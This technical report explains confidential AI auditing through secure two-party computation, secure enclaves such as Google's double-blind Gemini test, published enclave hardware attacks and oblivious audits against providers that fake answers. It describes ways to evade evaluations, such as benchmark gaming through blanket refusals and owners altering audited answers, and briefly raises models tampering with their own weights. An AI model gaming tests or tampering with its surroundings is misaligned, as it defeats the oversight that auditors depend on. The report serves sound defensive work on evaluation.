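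For these reasons NIST tells owners of face recognition systems to measure their own algorithm on their own images, with a testing laboratory's help if necessary. The laboratory would then hold both the vendor's software and the owner's photographs, but it would lack NIST's long record and independence from the market. Companies put up with the arrangement at NIST partly because, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* notes, many contracts demand or expect a NIST result. A hospital with patient records and a small company with a valuable model may find nobody they both trust in the same way. They could instead use secure two-party computation, which doesn't require a third party to hold both the records and the model.

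## Testing a hidden model on hidden data with secure two-party computation

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a company's model reads X-rays before buying it. The hospital can't freely share its patients' images, and the company won't share its weights. Secure two-party computation lets two sides run a joint calculation over a network using a secret input from each, and neither learns anything about the other's input beyond what the result reveals. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the 1980s with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth.

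Here the hospital is the auditor, its X-rays are the audit set, and the company is the model owner. Because the company never sees the X-rays, the hospital can reuse them to test the next model, as NIST does with its photographs.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions. Suppose the hospital has an input of 5 and the company has a weight of 3. They agree to use only the whole numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around at either end, so 105 counts as 5 and −4 counts as 96. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers.

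Each party splits its secret into two shares that add up to it. The hospital picks 61 at random, sends it to the company and keeps 44, because 44 + 61 = 105. The company learns nothing from the 61, because it could be a share of any number. The company splits its weight the same way, sending 28 to the hospital and keeping 75.

The parties also need a prepared triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product, here 2, 7 and 14. A helper called a dealer can make the triple and hand out shares of it, or the parties can make it together beforehand using encryption. Either way, each party starts with only its own shares:

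| Number | Hospital's share | Company's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 44 | 61 | 5 |
| Weight | 28 | 75 | 3 |
| First random number | 90 | 12 | 2 |
| Second random number | 33 | 74 | 7 |
| Their product | 58 | 56 | 14 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of the 2 from its share of the input, and its share of the 7 from its share of the weight. The hospital gets 54 and 95, and the company gets 49 and 1.
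2. They exchange these results and add them up. Both now know that the input minus the first random number is 3, and that the weight minus the second is −4.
3. Each takes its share of the 14, adds 3 times its share of the 7, and subtracts 4 times its share of the 2. The hospital also adds 3 × −4, or −12. The hospital ends up with 85 and the company with 30.
4. The two shares add up to 115, which counts as 15.

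This works because 5 × 3 equals (2 + 3) × (7 − 4), which expands to 14 + 3 × 7 − 4 × 2 − 12. Each party can calculate its part of that sum from its own shares.

The company sees the 3 from step 2 but can't work out the input, because an input of 50 and a random number of 47 would also have given 3. The hospital knows its own input, so it can work out that the first random number was 2, but the second random number still hides the weight. The parties must use each triple only once. If they reused one for a second input of 9, step 2 would give 7, and the company would learn that the second input was 4 higher than the first.

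If the parties completed step 4, the hospital could divide 15 by 5 and find the weight. In a real test, they therefore keep the product in shares and continue calculating. They can add hidden numbers without exchanging messages, because each party adds its own shares. They combine shares only for the final answer.

### Why comparisons cost more

Between its multiplications, a neural network applies activation functions, such as one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To apply this function, the parties must find out whether a hidden number is negative. In the two-digit system, 0 to 49 can stand for positive numbers and 50 to 99 for negative ones. If the hospital's share is 85 and the company's is 30, the total is 115, which counts as 15. If the company's share is 70 instead, the total is 155, which counts as 55, or −45. Neither party can tell the sign from its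 own share, so they have to work it out together without revealing their shares. This takes a series of small hidden calculations that usually need several rounds of messages.

If the parties store the fractions 1.25 and 2.50 as 125 and 250, the product is 31,250, which has four decimal places instead of two. They have to drop two digits, and to do so correctly they again need to know about carries. Language models also use smoother functions that involve exponentials and division. Systems usually approximate these, for example by dividing the number line into intervals, finding which interval the hidden number is in, and applying a simple formula for that interval.

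In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on encrypted data. Large matrix multiplications account for most of the computation when a transformer runs normally. Under secure computation, they need only one round of messages, and the other functions account for most of the overhead.

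Some newer systems exchange fewer messages by preparing more in advance. The dealer gives each party a one-time key for every comparison. During the test, the parties reveal the hidden number plus a random mask, and each applies its key to get a share of the yes-or-no answer. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) measured the keys that an earlier system, SIGMA, needed to run BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. A single input of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) required 18 GB of keys, which the paper's own system reduced to 13.7 GB. Even with these keys, activation functions and similar steps took 56% of SIGMA's running time on that model.

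### Chest X-rays from seven sites

*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether secure two-party computation changes a medical model's results. The model was a network with 7 million parameters that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings on a chest X-ray. It had been entered in a public competition based on CheXpert, a large American collection of chest X-rays.

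The researchers ran it on 1,149 images from seven sites, all labelled by radiologists. CheXpert's private test set supplied 668 images, and three hospitals and three outpatient imaging centres in India supplied the other 481. Microsoft Research's CrypTFlow2 software turned the network's structure, without its weights, into one program for the company and one for the hospital. The company's program read the weights, the hospital's program read an image, and the two exchanged messages to compute the predictions.

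The team scored the model by AUROC, the probability that a random X-ray showing a condition gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. The average was 0.89 on the American images and 0.90 on the Indian ones, with or without encryption. Encryption made the largest difference for enlarged hearts on the American images, where the model scored 0.88 without it and 0.90 with it. The team also measured how close the predicted probabilities were to the truth, and the results with and without encryption matched to three decimal places for every condition, so encryption probably doesn't explain that gap.

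The researchers also tested for differences between the two sets of outputs and found no statistically significant ones. Comparing the two predictions for each image would have been a stricter test, but they don't report doing this.

Each encrypted prediction took 15 minutes and 60 GB of traffic, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary prediction on a 0.3 MB image. Running all 1,149 images one after another would take 12 days and send 69 terabytes. More machines would shorten the time but not reduce the traffic. The two computers were connected at 3 gigabits per second. On a 100-megabit line, the traffic alone would take 80 minutes per image.

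Soin and colleagues argue that this can still be quicker than signing an agreement to share patient data or a model, which can take weeks or months. They didn't estimate the computing cost or compare it with the legal costs. They also ran both sides of the calculation themselves, on two virtual machines, so the study shows that the calculation works but not that lawyers for a hospital and a company would accept it.

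Small models now run far faster. A system that won a track of a 2026 privacy competition took under 10 milliseconds on average to predict whether a drug will bind to a protein, according to *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026). At that speed, 10,000 predictions would take under two minutes. But the weights and the protein were public, and the designers had built the model to do as little work as possible on the drug, the only secret input. An audit of a confidential model has to hide the weights as well.

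### TRUCE and language models

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, applied the same family of Microsoft software, EzPC, to language models. They wanted to keep benchmarks out of training data, and they cite a survey estimating that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks by sending them to commercial models. TRUCE is an open-source platform on which a model owner and the holder of a private benchmark can agree to a test and publish the result on a leaderboard. The two sides choose one of five arrangements, depending on whom they trust:

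- If they trust the model owner, the benchmark holder sends the items to the owner's model over the internet, and the owner promises not to train on them.
- If they trust the benchmark holder, it runs the model on its own computers. This suits models whose weights are already public.
- If they trust a third party, it receives both the model and the items, as NIST does.
- If they trust the hardware, a secure enclave receives both.
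- If they trust nobody, they use EzPC.

Rajore and colleagues compared the last three arrangements on public models and data sets. Times are per test item, and the traffic is for the whole test set:

| Model and test | Items | Third party | Enclave | EzPC | Traffic with EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, SST2 | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 75.7 TB |
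| Llama 2 7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.053 s | 0.054 s | 12.3 s | 199 TB |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.0006 s | 0.0006 s | 0.33 s | 3.2 TB |

In the Llama 2 test, the model predicts the last word of a passage. Running the whole test set would take nearly 18 hours with EzPC, compared with under five minutes at a trusted third party. Rajore and colleagues call EzPC's overhead tractable, but they connected the two computers at 24 gigabits per second. On a 1-gigabit line, sending the 199 terabytes of traffic would take between nine and 18 days, depending on how evenly it splits between the two directions.

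EzPC ran these tests with SIGMA, which depends on a dealer. The Llama 2 traffic is about 39 GB per item, but Das and colleagues report that SIGMA's one-time keys take up 255 to 419 GB per query for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the table seems to leave out making and delivering the keys. The dealer is a third party that both sides have to trust. It doesn't need to see the model or the items, but if it colluded with one side, it could remove the random masks that protect the other side's secrets.

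### Checking a benchmark nobody may read

If the model owner can't read the test items, it can't tell whether they are good. Rajore and colleagues suggest two ways for an outside reviewer to check them. If software can measure quality, one is for the parties to run that software as another secure computation and reveal only whether the benchmark passed.

Otherwise, the reviewer can read a sample, much as in NoCherry. The benchmark holder commits to every item, then opens 100 picked at random by the reviewer instead of a public beacon. If more than 5% of the items are bad, the chance that all 100 are good is below 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

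Under this rule, a good benchmark with 1% bad items would pass only 37% of the time, so a reviewer would probably want to allow a few bad items. The rule also applies to each item separately, so it can miss a skewed selection. In the bank example, an audit set in which the bank had replaced 60 declined women with approved ones would pass, because every application in it is genuine. The reviewer therefore also has to compare the mix of items with the population the test is about.

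A dishonest holder could still show the reviewer a good benchmark and then use a different one in the test. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues propose that the holder give the reviewer and the model owner the same commitments to the benchmark items, then prove in zero knowledge that the test used those items.

### What large models cost now

Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024. It had not grown further by July 2026, when they stopped collecting papers, although the largest public models had passed a trillion. They took the published running times of four leading systems and projected them to larger models. The times are for one pass through the model, which produces one token:

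| System | Parties | 7–13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 s | about 2 min | about 6 min |
| PUMA | Three | 164 s | about 27 min | about 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 s | about 2.3 h | about 13 h |
| NEXUS, 32 queries at once | Two | 52 s per query | about 8 min | about 44 min |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token. SIGMA looks fastest partly because its times exclude preparation. At 70 billion parameters, its keys would total about 1.4 terabytes per query. Sending them over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes, compared with two minutes for the calculation.

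These figures are rough, and the systems are hard to compare. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. For BumbleBee on a 7-billion-parameter model, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token instead of 14.

Short answers take much less time to test than long ones. The newest system in this group, by Ma and colleagues, took 8.9 seconds to run a 7-billion-parameter model on a 64-token input. At that speed, a test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about a day on one pair of machines and use 1.3 million gigabytes of keys. Their system normally treats the weights as public, so testing a confidential model would take more resources. At PUMA's 164 seconds per token, generating 200-token answers to 10,000 questions would take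 more than ten years.

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) saves time by encrypting only the parts of an image classifier that matter most for its accuracy and sending the rest to the data holder unencrypted. This cut running time and memory by up to 97%. The model works badly without the encrypted parts, so the data holder can't simply take and use it. But an owner who regards all the weights as a trade secret would still be giving most of them away.

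Every system of this kind also needs the model owner to run the protocol, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, so an auditor can't use one on an unwilling company. Even willing companies could use secure enclaves instead, which need much less computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls enclaves the only pragmatic protection for language models at present. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put the extra computing for enclaves at under 5%. They also mention that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, has evaluated encrypted imaging models in an enclave.

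### When one side breaks the rules

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 are secure only against a party that follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives. Four also protect against a party that cheats, and the level of protection in the other three is unclear. EzPC's fast protocols are in the first group.

In an audit, the model's owner has a motive to cheat. Suppose the parties have tested 1,000 items, and each holds a share of the number of correct answers, which is 820. If the owner adds 60 to its share, the result becomes 880, and the auditor cannot detect the change. A dishonest auditor could also subtract 60 from its own share.

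Stronger protocols attach a check to every hidden number. The parties hold shares of the number and of its product with a secret key that neither knows. A party that alters its share of the number can't make the matching change to its share of the product, so the final check fails. These checks slow the computation. Researchers have started to build them into newer systems that use dealer-supplied keys, such as SHARK (2025).

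Even if both sides follow the rules, most systems don't hide the model's architecture or the length of each input. Developers of commercial language models often keep even the size of their models secret, so they may object to revealing the architecture.

The results also reveal something about the model. In the X-ray study, the hospital learned the model's predictions for every image, and a hospital with enough images could train its own model to imitate them. The parties could instead hide the correct answers in shares too, count the matches inside the computation, and reveal only the total. But an auditor who ran the test again with one item added could tell from the change in the total whether the model got that item right. The parties therefore need to agree on the size of the test and the number of runs. Soin and colleagues also mention adding random noise to the output.

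The tested model may also differ slightly from the real one. In 40 of the 62 systems the model's calculations are approximate, and in 14 the designers changed the model itself. Only seven run it exactly. The effect can be small. Across 13 combinations of models and tasks, Ma and colleagues found that their arithmetic changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.59 percentage points compared with ordinary computing. Such changes are unimportant for most purposes, but they could decide whether a model close to the pass mark passes.

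### Was it the right model?

Secure computation keeps the inputs secret, but it does not check where they came from. The company could enter a better model than the one it sells, and a hostile hospital could enter its most confusing X-rays. Because the company can't see the X-rays, it is less able to object to them than a model owner in commit-sample-prove, who sees the test items.

Both sides can limit this with commitments. The owner commits to its model, the auditor commits to its items, and each proves that its input to the computation matches its commitment. A customer can then ask for proof that the answers it receives come from the same model. The order of these steps matters less than in commit-sample-prove, because an owner that never sees the items can't tune its model to them. But the owner still learns the score each time, so it could make small improvements over many audits,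 as a face recognition company can at NIST.

*PrivaDE* (2025), a design for scoring data sets for sale, combines commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and a form of two-party computation that withstands cheating. For language models, the proofs would add to the times above, which cover only the computation. Rajore and colleagues note that software in an enclave can open the commitment and check the benchmark directly, so the holder doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof.

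## Google's Gemini model tested on private prompts in a secure enclave

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside organizations had tested one of its confidential models on prompts that Google could not read. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the tests double-blind because the testers could not see the model's weights either. The X-ray study achieved the same kind of secrecy with cryptography alone, but this required 60 GB of traffic per image. Google and its partners instead put the model and the prompts into one computer and relied on that computer's hardware to keep both private.

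The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the smaller models in Google's Gemini family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues describe the AVERI test in some detail and the Singapore test in a sentence or two. They report no scores for either test and don't say how many prompts AVERI used, so their paper is evidence about the procedure, not the model's safety.

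### What the chip protects and what it proves

A cloud company can normally read whatever its customers' programs hold in memory. It could also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer designed to prevent both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Intel's version, TDX, works with NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's arithmetic. The Intel processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the cloud company's software can't read or alter it. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the two chips encrypt the traffic between them. The processor creates a new encryption key for the memory each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

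In addition to encryption, the customer needs attestation, a report signed by the chip, to know which software is running inside the enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify that chip's signature. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting hashes. The customer compares them with the hashes of the software it expects.

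A dishonest host could still misuse a genuine report. It could replace the agreed software and then resend a report made before the change, so the customer supplies a new random number each time and accepts only a report that contains it. The host could also pass on a report from an enclave running the agreed software while collecting the customer's data on another machine. To prevent this, the enclave generates a new pair of keys when it starts and includes the public key in its report. The customer uses that key to set up the encrypted connection, so only the enclave that produced the report can read the data sent over it.

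Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. A program that copied every prompt to an outside server would still get a valid attestation report. Designers therefore remove keyboard, screen and remote login access from the enclave's operating system, and block or restrict outgoing messages. Someone also has to read the code before anyone sends in confidential data.

### From a mock model to shutdown

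Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has two users who also need protection from each other. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit organization OpenMined, manages their dealings. Applied to Google and AVERI, the procedure that Trask and colleagues set out works like this:

1. Google provides a mock interface, a fake model that accepts prompts and returns answers in the right format. AVERI can write and try out its test code on it without touching the real weights. If the model has a standard interface, Google can simply say which one.
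2. One side starts an enclave with a cloud company and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks the software.
4. Each side uploads its files over an encrypted connection. Google sends the weights and the inference code, which is the program that runs the model. AVERI sends the prompts and its test code.
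5. Each side reads the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

Each side reads the other's code, which is awkward because the inference code may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let either side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. These functions, such as matrix multiplication, compute locally and cannot send anything out. A companion tool to PySyft checks that the hidden code keeps to the list. AVERI could then be confident that Google's hidden code was unable to send out the prompts, even though AVERI couldn't see how that code arranged its calculations.

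The list does not show what the hidden code computes. AILuminate tests for harmful answers, so a program that refused every alarming prompt would score very well, whatever model was behind it. AVERI could guard against this by sending some harmless prompts to the enclave and to the public Gemini service and comparing the answers. This check would be imperfect, since the public service may add filters or instructions that the model in the enclave lacks. Trask and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

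### Prompts that no model had processed

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. When a tester sends a private prompt to a company's model over the internet, the company's servers receive it in readable form, and it could then end up in training data by mistake.

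AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set, which MLCommons had never run through any model. Hiding the prompts in an enclave would have achieved nothing if Google's servers had already received them in an ordinary test. A prompt that had gone only to another company's model would be a smaller risk, but a tester can't trace where that company's logs went. Using a reserve set avoids the need to investigate each prompt's history. The public has to trust MLCommons that the set is unused, since neither the prompts nor a commitment to them is public.

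The prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers wrote them under strict confidentiality agreements. AVERI representatives had belonged to the MLCommons groups that defined the hazards and decided what counts as a violation, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely within those groups.

AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, decrypted the model's outputs afterwards, and had its own staff grade them. Trask and colleagues' overview diagram of the method shows only totals leaving the enclave, but in this test the auditor could read every answer. Reading the answers helps when grading calls for judgement, as it often does with answers about weapons or self-harm. It also means that the secrecy of the prompts depends on the security of AVERI's computers and how carefully its staff handle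 the prompts. A grader who pasted a prompt and its answer into a commercial chatbot for a second opinion would expose the prompt.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either test. Google therefore can't train its next model on them, and if the enclave worked as intended, AVERI can use the same prompts again. But Google can't tell whether the prompts were reasonable or the grading was correct. Trask and colleagues don't explain how AVERI and MLCommons selected the prompts from the reserve set, and they mention no random draw or outside reviewer. A reviewer trusted by both sides could have read a sample of the prompts, as in TRUCE, and checked some of the grades.

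### A rehearsal with GPT-2

Two years earlier, OpenMined had tried the same idea with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential data. Each side also provided a mock version of its material so a researcher could write the test code without access to the originals.

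The whole process, with everyone on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on the code and the rules and approving them. A larger test would need more computing time, but the approvals might not take much longer, because the code to review is the same for five questions or 5,000.

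Participants wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them read certificates. They still didn't have one in 2026. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle in the Gemini test was legal agreements and code review rather than computing, but they don't say how long these took.

Running a model in a secure enclave adds little computing compared with two-party computation. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and give no timing for the Gemini test. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the results, says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that its newer Blackwell GPUs run at up to 98% of their normal speed in protected mode.

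The Gemini test used one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, which limits how large the model could have been. Models with trillions of parameters need many GPUs, and NVIDIA says its protected mode on Blackwell covers up to eight GPUs at once. Trask and colleagues say their next step is larger clusters. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model.

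The 2024 test was easier to check in one respect, because everything about GPT-2 was public and both sides could read all the code. The enclave ran on the cloud of Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions. In the 2026 test, the model was secret, and Google owned both the model and the computer it ran on.

### What AVERI had to take from Google

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company can break an enclave's secrecy only by colluding with the chip manufacturer. To ensure this, the method they describe lets anyone rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hashes, and has each user check the attestation report without relying on a central service. The Gemini test did not fully meet either condition, as they acknowledge, and some of Google's code could not be checked.

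| What AVERI relied on | Who provided it | Could AVERI check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption and chip signatures | Intel and NVIDIA | No, the lowest layers are closed |
| Signing and verification of the attestation report | Google | Not independently |
| The enclave's operating system | Google | The source code, but not that the running copy came from it |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Yes, the code is open |
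| Gemini's inference code | Google | Only in part |
| That the weights were those of the public model | Google | No check reported |

The inference code used both open-source functions and Google's own. Replacing all of Google's functions would have taken too much engineering work for the project, so nobody outside Google could inspect every part of the code or confirm that it kept to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's model server communicated with the rest of the software through a channel that works only inside one machine, so the prompts had no obvious route out. But a hidden function could in principle do something that the visible code does not.

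AVERI had a different problem with the operating system, whose hash it couldn't reproduce. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source code without them gets a different hash and can't tell whether the difference comes from the keys or from something else. AVERI had to trust that the published hash was correct.

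Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Together, these limits meant that AVERI relied on Google to confirm that software built by Google was running properly on Google's machine. Google would not have needed to collude with Intel to read the prompts.

The test still gave AVERI much more protection than an ordinary one. Prompts sent to a company's public service pass through systems that many employees operate, and an engineer who has never heard of the benchmark could add them to a training set by accident. In the enclave, somebody would have had to write code to steal the prompts, or falsify a report, and then keep quiet about it. An enclave run this way protects well against carelessness but less well against a determined owner. Google presents it mainly as a defence against contaminated benchmarks, and contamination is often accidental.

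Google took little risk, because the weights stayed on its own cloud and it could read AVERI's test code before approving it. If AVERI had hosted the enclave elsewhere, Google would have had to rely on the hardware as much as AVERI did.

Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could help test models that might try to tamper with their own weights or surroundings. They expect that tampering would make the hash stop matching and the enclave halt. But the chip measures the software when it loads, and NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. To catch a later change, some part of the software would have to keep measuring the rest and stop the machine if anything differed.

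An enclave could also support auditors who need a model's weights, for example to see which internal signals precede a harmful answer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that auditors need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. Google could approve code that takes such measurements inside the enclave and releases only a summary, though it would want to be sure that the summary didn't reveal too much about the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on secure evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

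### Published attacks on enclave hardware

Even a flawless procedure depends on the chip's secrets staying protected. If the signing key leaks, anyone who has it can sign a report for any software, and the customer's checks will all succeed.

In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks had worked only on an older type of memory, but this one worked on the newest Intel and AMD enclaves. It affects TDX, which Google used in the Gemini test. The researchers also showed that the attack breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that relies on the processor's enclave. TEE.fail shows that Trask and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that a cloud company could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting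 the memory.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD planned no fix for the attack because its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks, and that Intel maintained a similar position. The researchers recommended software changes, which are likely to be expensive. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. Designers of new systems often exclude physical attacks from their threat models too, as in *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about large generative models on TDX and the H100.

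Excluding physical attacks is usually reasonable, because a cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from spying on its customers. In the Gemini test, however, Google had physical access to the machine and was also the company being tested. There is no sign that Google used this access to cheat, and it would have had easier ways to do so. But if later tests close off those ways, physical access will be the main one left.

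Other attacks need no access to the hardware. In 2024, researchers at the University of Lübeck showed how to bypass one of TDX's own defences and recover secret keys, SecurityWeek reported. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. Those keys are supposed to change with the version of the chip's internal software, so that a machine running an old, vulnerable version can't pass as up to date. Trask and colleagues rely on the same principle when they argue that a machine can't produce a false report of what it runs. The Gemini test used Intel hardware, so this attack doesn't apply directly.

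*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues for using enclaves anyway, because Intel and AMD have issued patches for the known software weaknesses and faking a valid attestation takes rare expertise. The paper proposes that scientists use enclaves to prove that they ran their experiments, and few scientists could forge an attestation. The argument is weaker for a company that runs data centres and employs hardware security specialists.

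A cloud company with no stake in the result could host the enclave, as Microsoft did in 2024. Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre, where a physical attack could expose the model as well as the prompts.

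## Hiding which answers the auditor will check

For the enclave test, Google had to load its weights into a machine that also ran an outsider's code, and AVERI had to trust hardware in Google's possession. R²esPIR, a protocol from August 2026, avoids both requirements. The owner runs the model on its own computers and sees every question, but it can't tell which of its answers the auditor will read. Godinot, Azogagh, Ferry and Gambs describe the protocol in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. They cite an episode at Meta to show why an auditor would want this secrecy.

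### Searches that Meta could see

Anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword in Meta's public database, the Ad Library. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents showing that Meta had realized Japanese regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scam ads. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion if done worldwide.

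Meta staff found the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta feared.

A Meta spokesman denied that this was misleading, saying that staff had removed the ads from the platforms as well as from the library. But staff had written that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Finding no scam ads with popular search terms is weak evidence about scam ads that use other words.

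An owner that knows which cases an auditor will check can fix those and leave the rest alone. This takes much less work than fixing the whole system, and the auditor sees the same result. Meta changed its actual service, but the owner of a prediction model can deceive the auditor with even less work by sending false answers and leaving the model as it is.

### Two altered answers out of 400

Suppose an auditor sends an owner 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and passes the model if the gap between the two approval rates is within a set limit. One altered answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so an owner whose gap is one point over the limit needs to alter only two. In general, the owner has to alter at least

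(gap − limit) × size of the smaller group

answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, a single alteration would move their rate by 2.5 points and would be enough on its own. The bank in the earlier example, with its 18-point gap and 500 applicants of each sex, could get under a five-point limit by altering 65 answers.

The auditor can catch false answers with canaries, which are test items whose honest model answer it already knows. It might have submitted them earlier through the owner's public service, like any other customer. If the owner's answer in the audit differs, the auditor knows that somebody altered it. Godinot and colleagues put the chance of catching an owner at

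1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*,

where *n* is the number of items, *m* the number of altered answers and *k* the number of canaries. The remaining term, *q*, is the chance that the owner fails to recognize a canary. With *q* = 0.8 and two altered answers out of 400, each canary has a 0.4% chance of exposing the owner. Five canaries catch it about 2% of the time, and 50 about 18%.

An owner that keeps logs could search them for audit items that somebody had submitted before, which is one reason to set *q* below 1. Godinot and colleagues also suggest having members of the public label the canaries, but those labels give the correct answer rather than the model's. The credit models in their experiments are wrong about 18% of the time, so an honest owner would seem to have altered nearly one canary in five.

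### Fetching an answer without revealing which one

R²esPIR makes the owner answer many more questions than the auditor will check:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a candidate pool, say 2,000 applications.
2. The owner runs its model on all of them and commits to the list of answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks an audit set of 400, including its canaries, and retrieves those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups, compares the canaries with the answers it already has, and passes or fails the model.

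The third step uses private information retrieval, a way to fetch one entry from someone else's list without the owner learning which one. Downloading the whole list would also hide the auditor's choice, but it would give the auditor 2,000 answers instead of 400, and every answer reveals a little about the confidential model. R²esPIR instead uses a kind of encryption that lets the owner add encrypted numbers together, and multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows, without being able to read the encrypted numbers.

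Suppose the list holds five answers, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means "approve", and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the owner. The encryption mixes in fresh randomness each time, so the owner can't tell which number is the 1. The owner multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results, which come to 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The total is still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The owner has to include every answer in the sum because it doesn't know which one the auditor wants.

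R²esPIR uses a faster version, VeriSimplePIR (de Castro and Lee, 2024), which arranges the answers in a grid so that the auditor sends one encrypted number per column instead of one per answer. VeriSimplePIR also ties every reply to a single fixed list, so even a dishonest owner can't switch answers partway through.

The grid may reveal more answers than the owner intends. The encrypted reply covers the whole chosen column, so an auditor who kept all of it could apparently decrypt every answer there, although Godinot and colleagues write that the auditor learns only the answers in the audit set. With 2,000 answers in a grid of about 45 columns, 400 retrievals could uncover nearly the whole list. To prevent this, the owner would need a stricter form of retrieval that protects the list as well as the query.

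### Where the 220 altered answers come from

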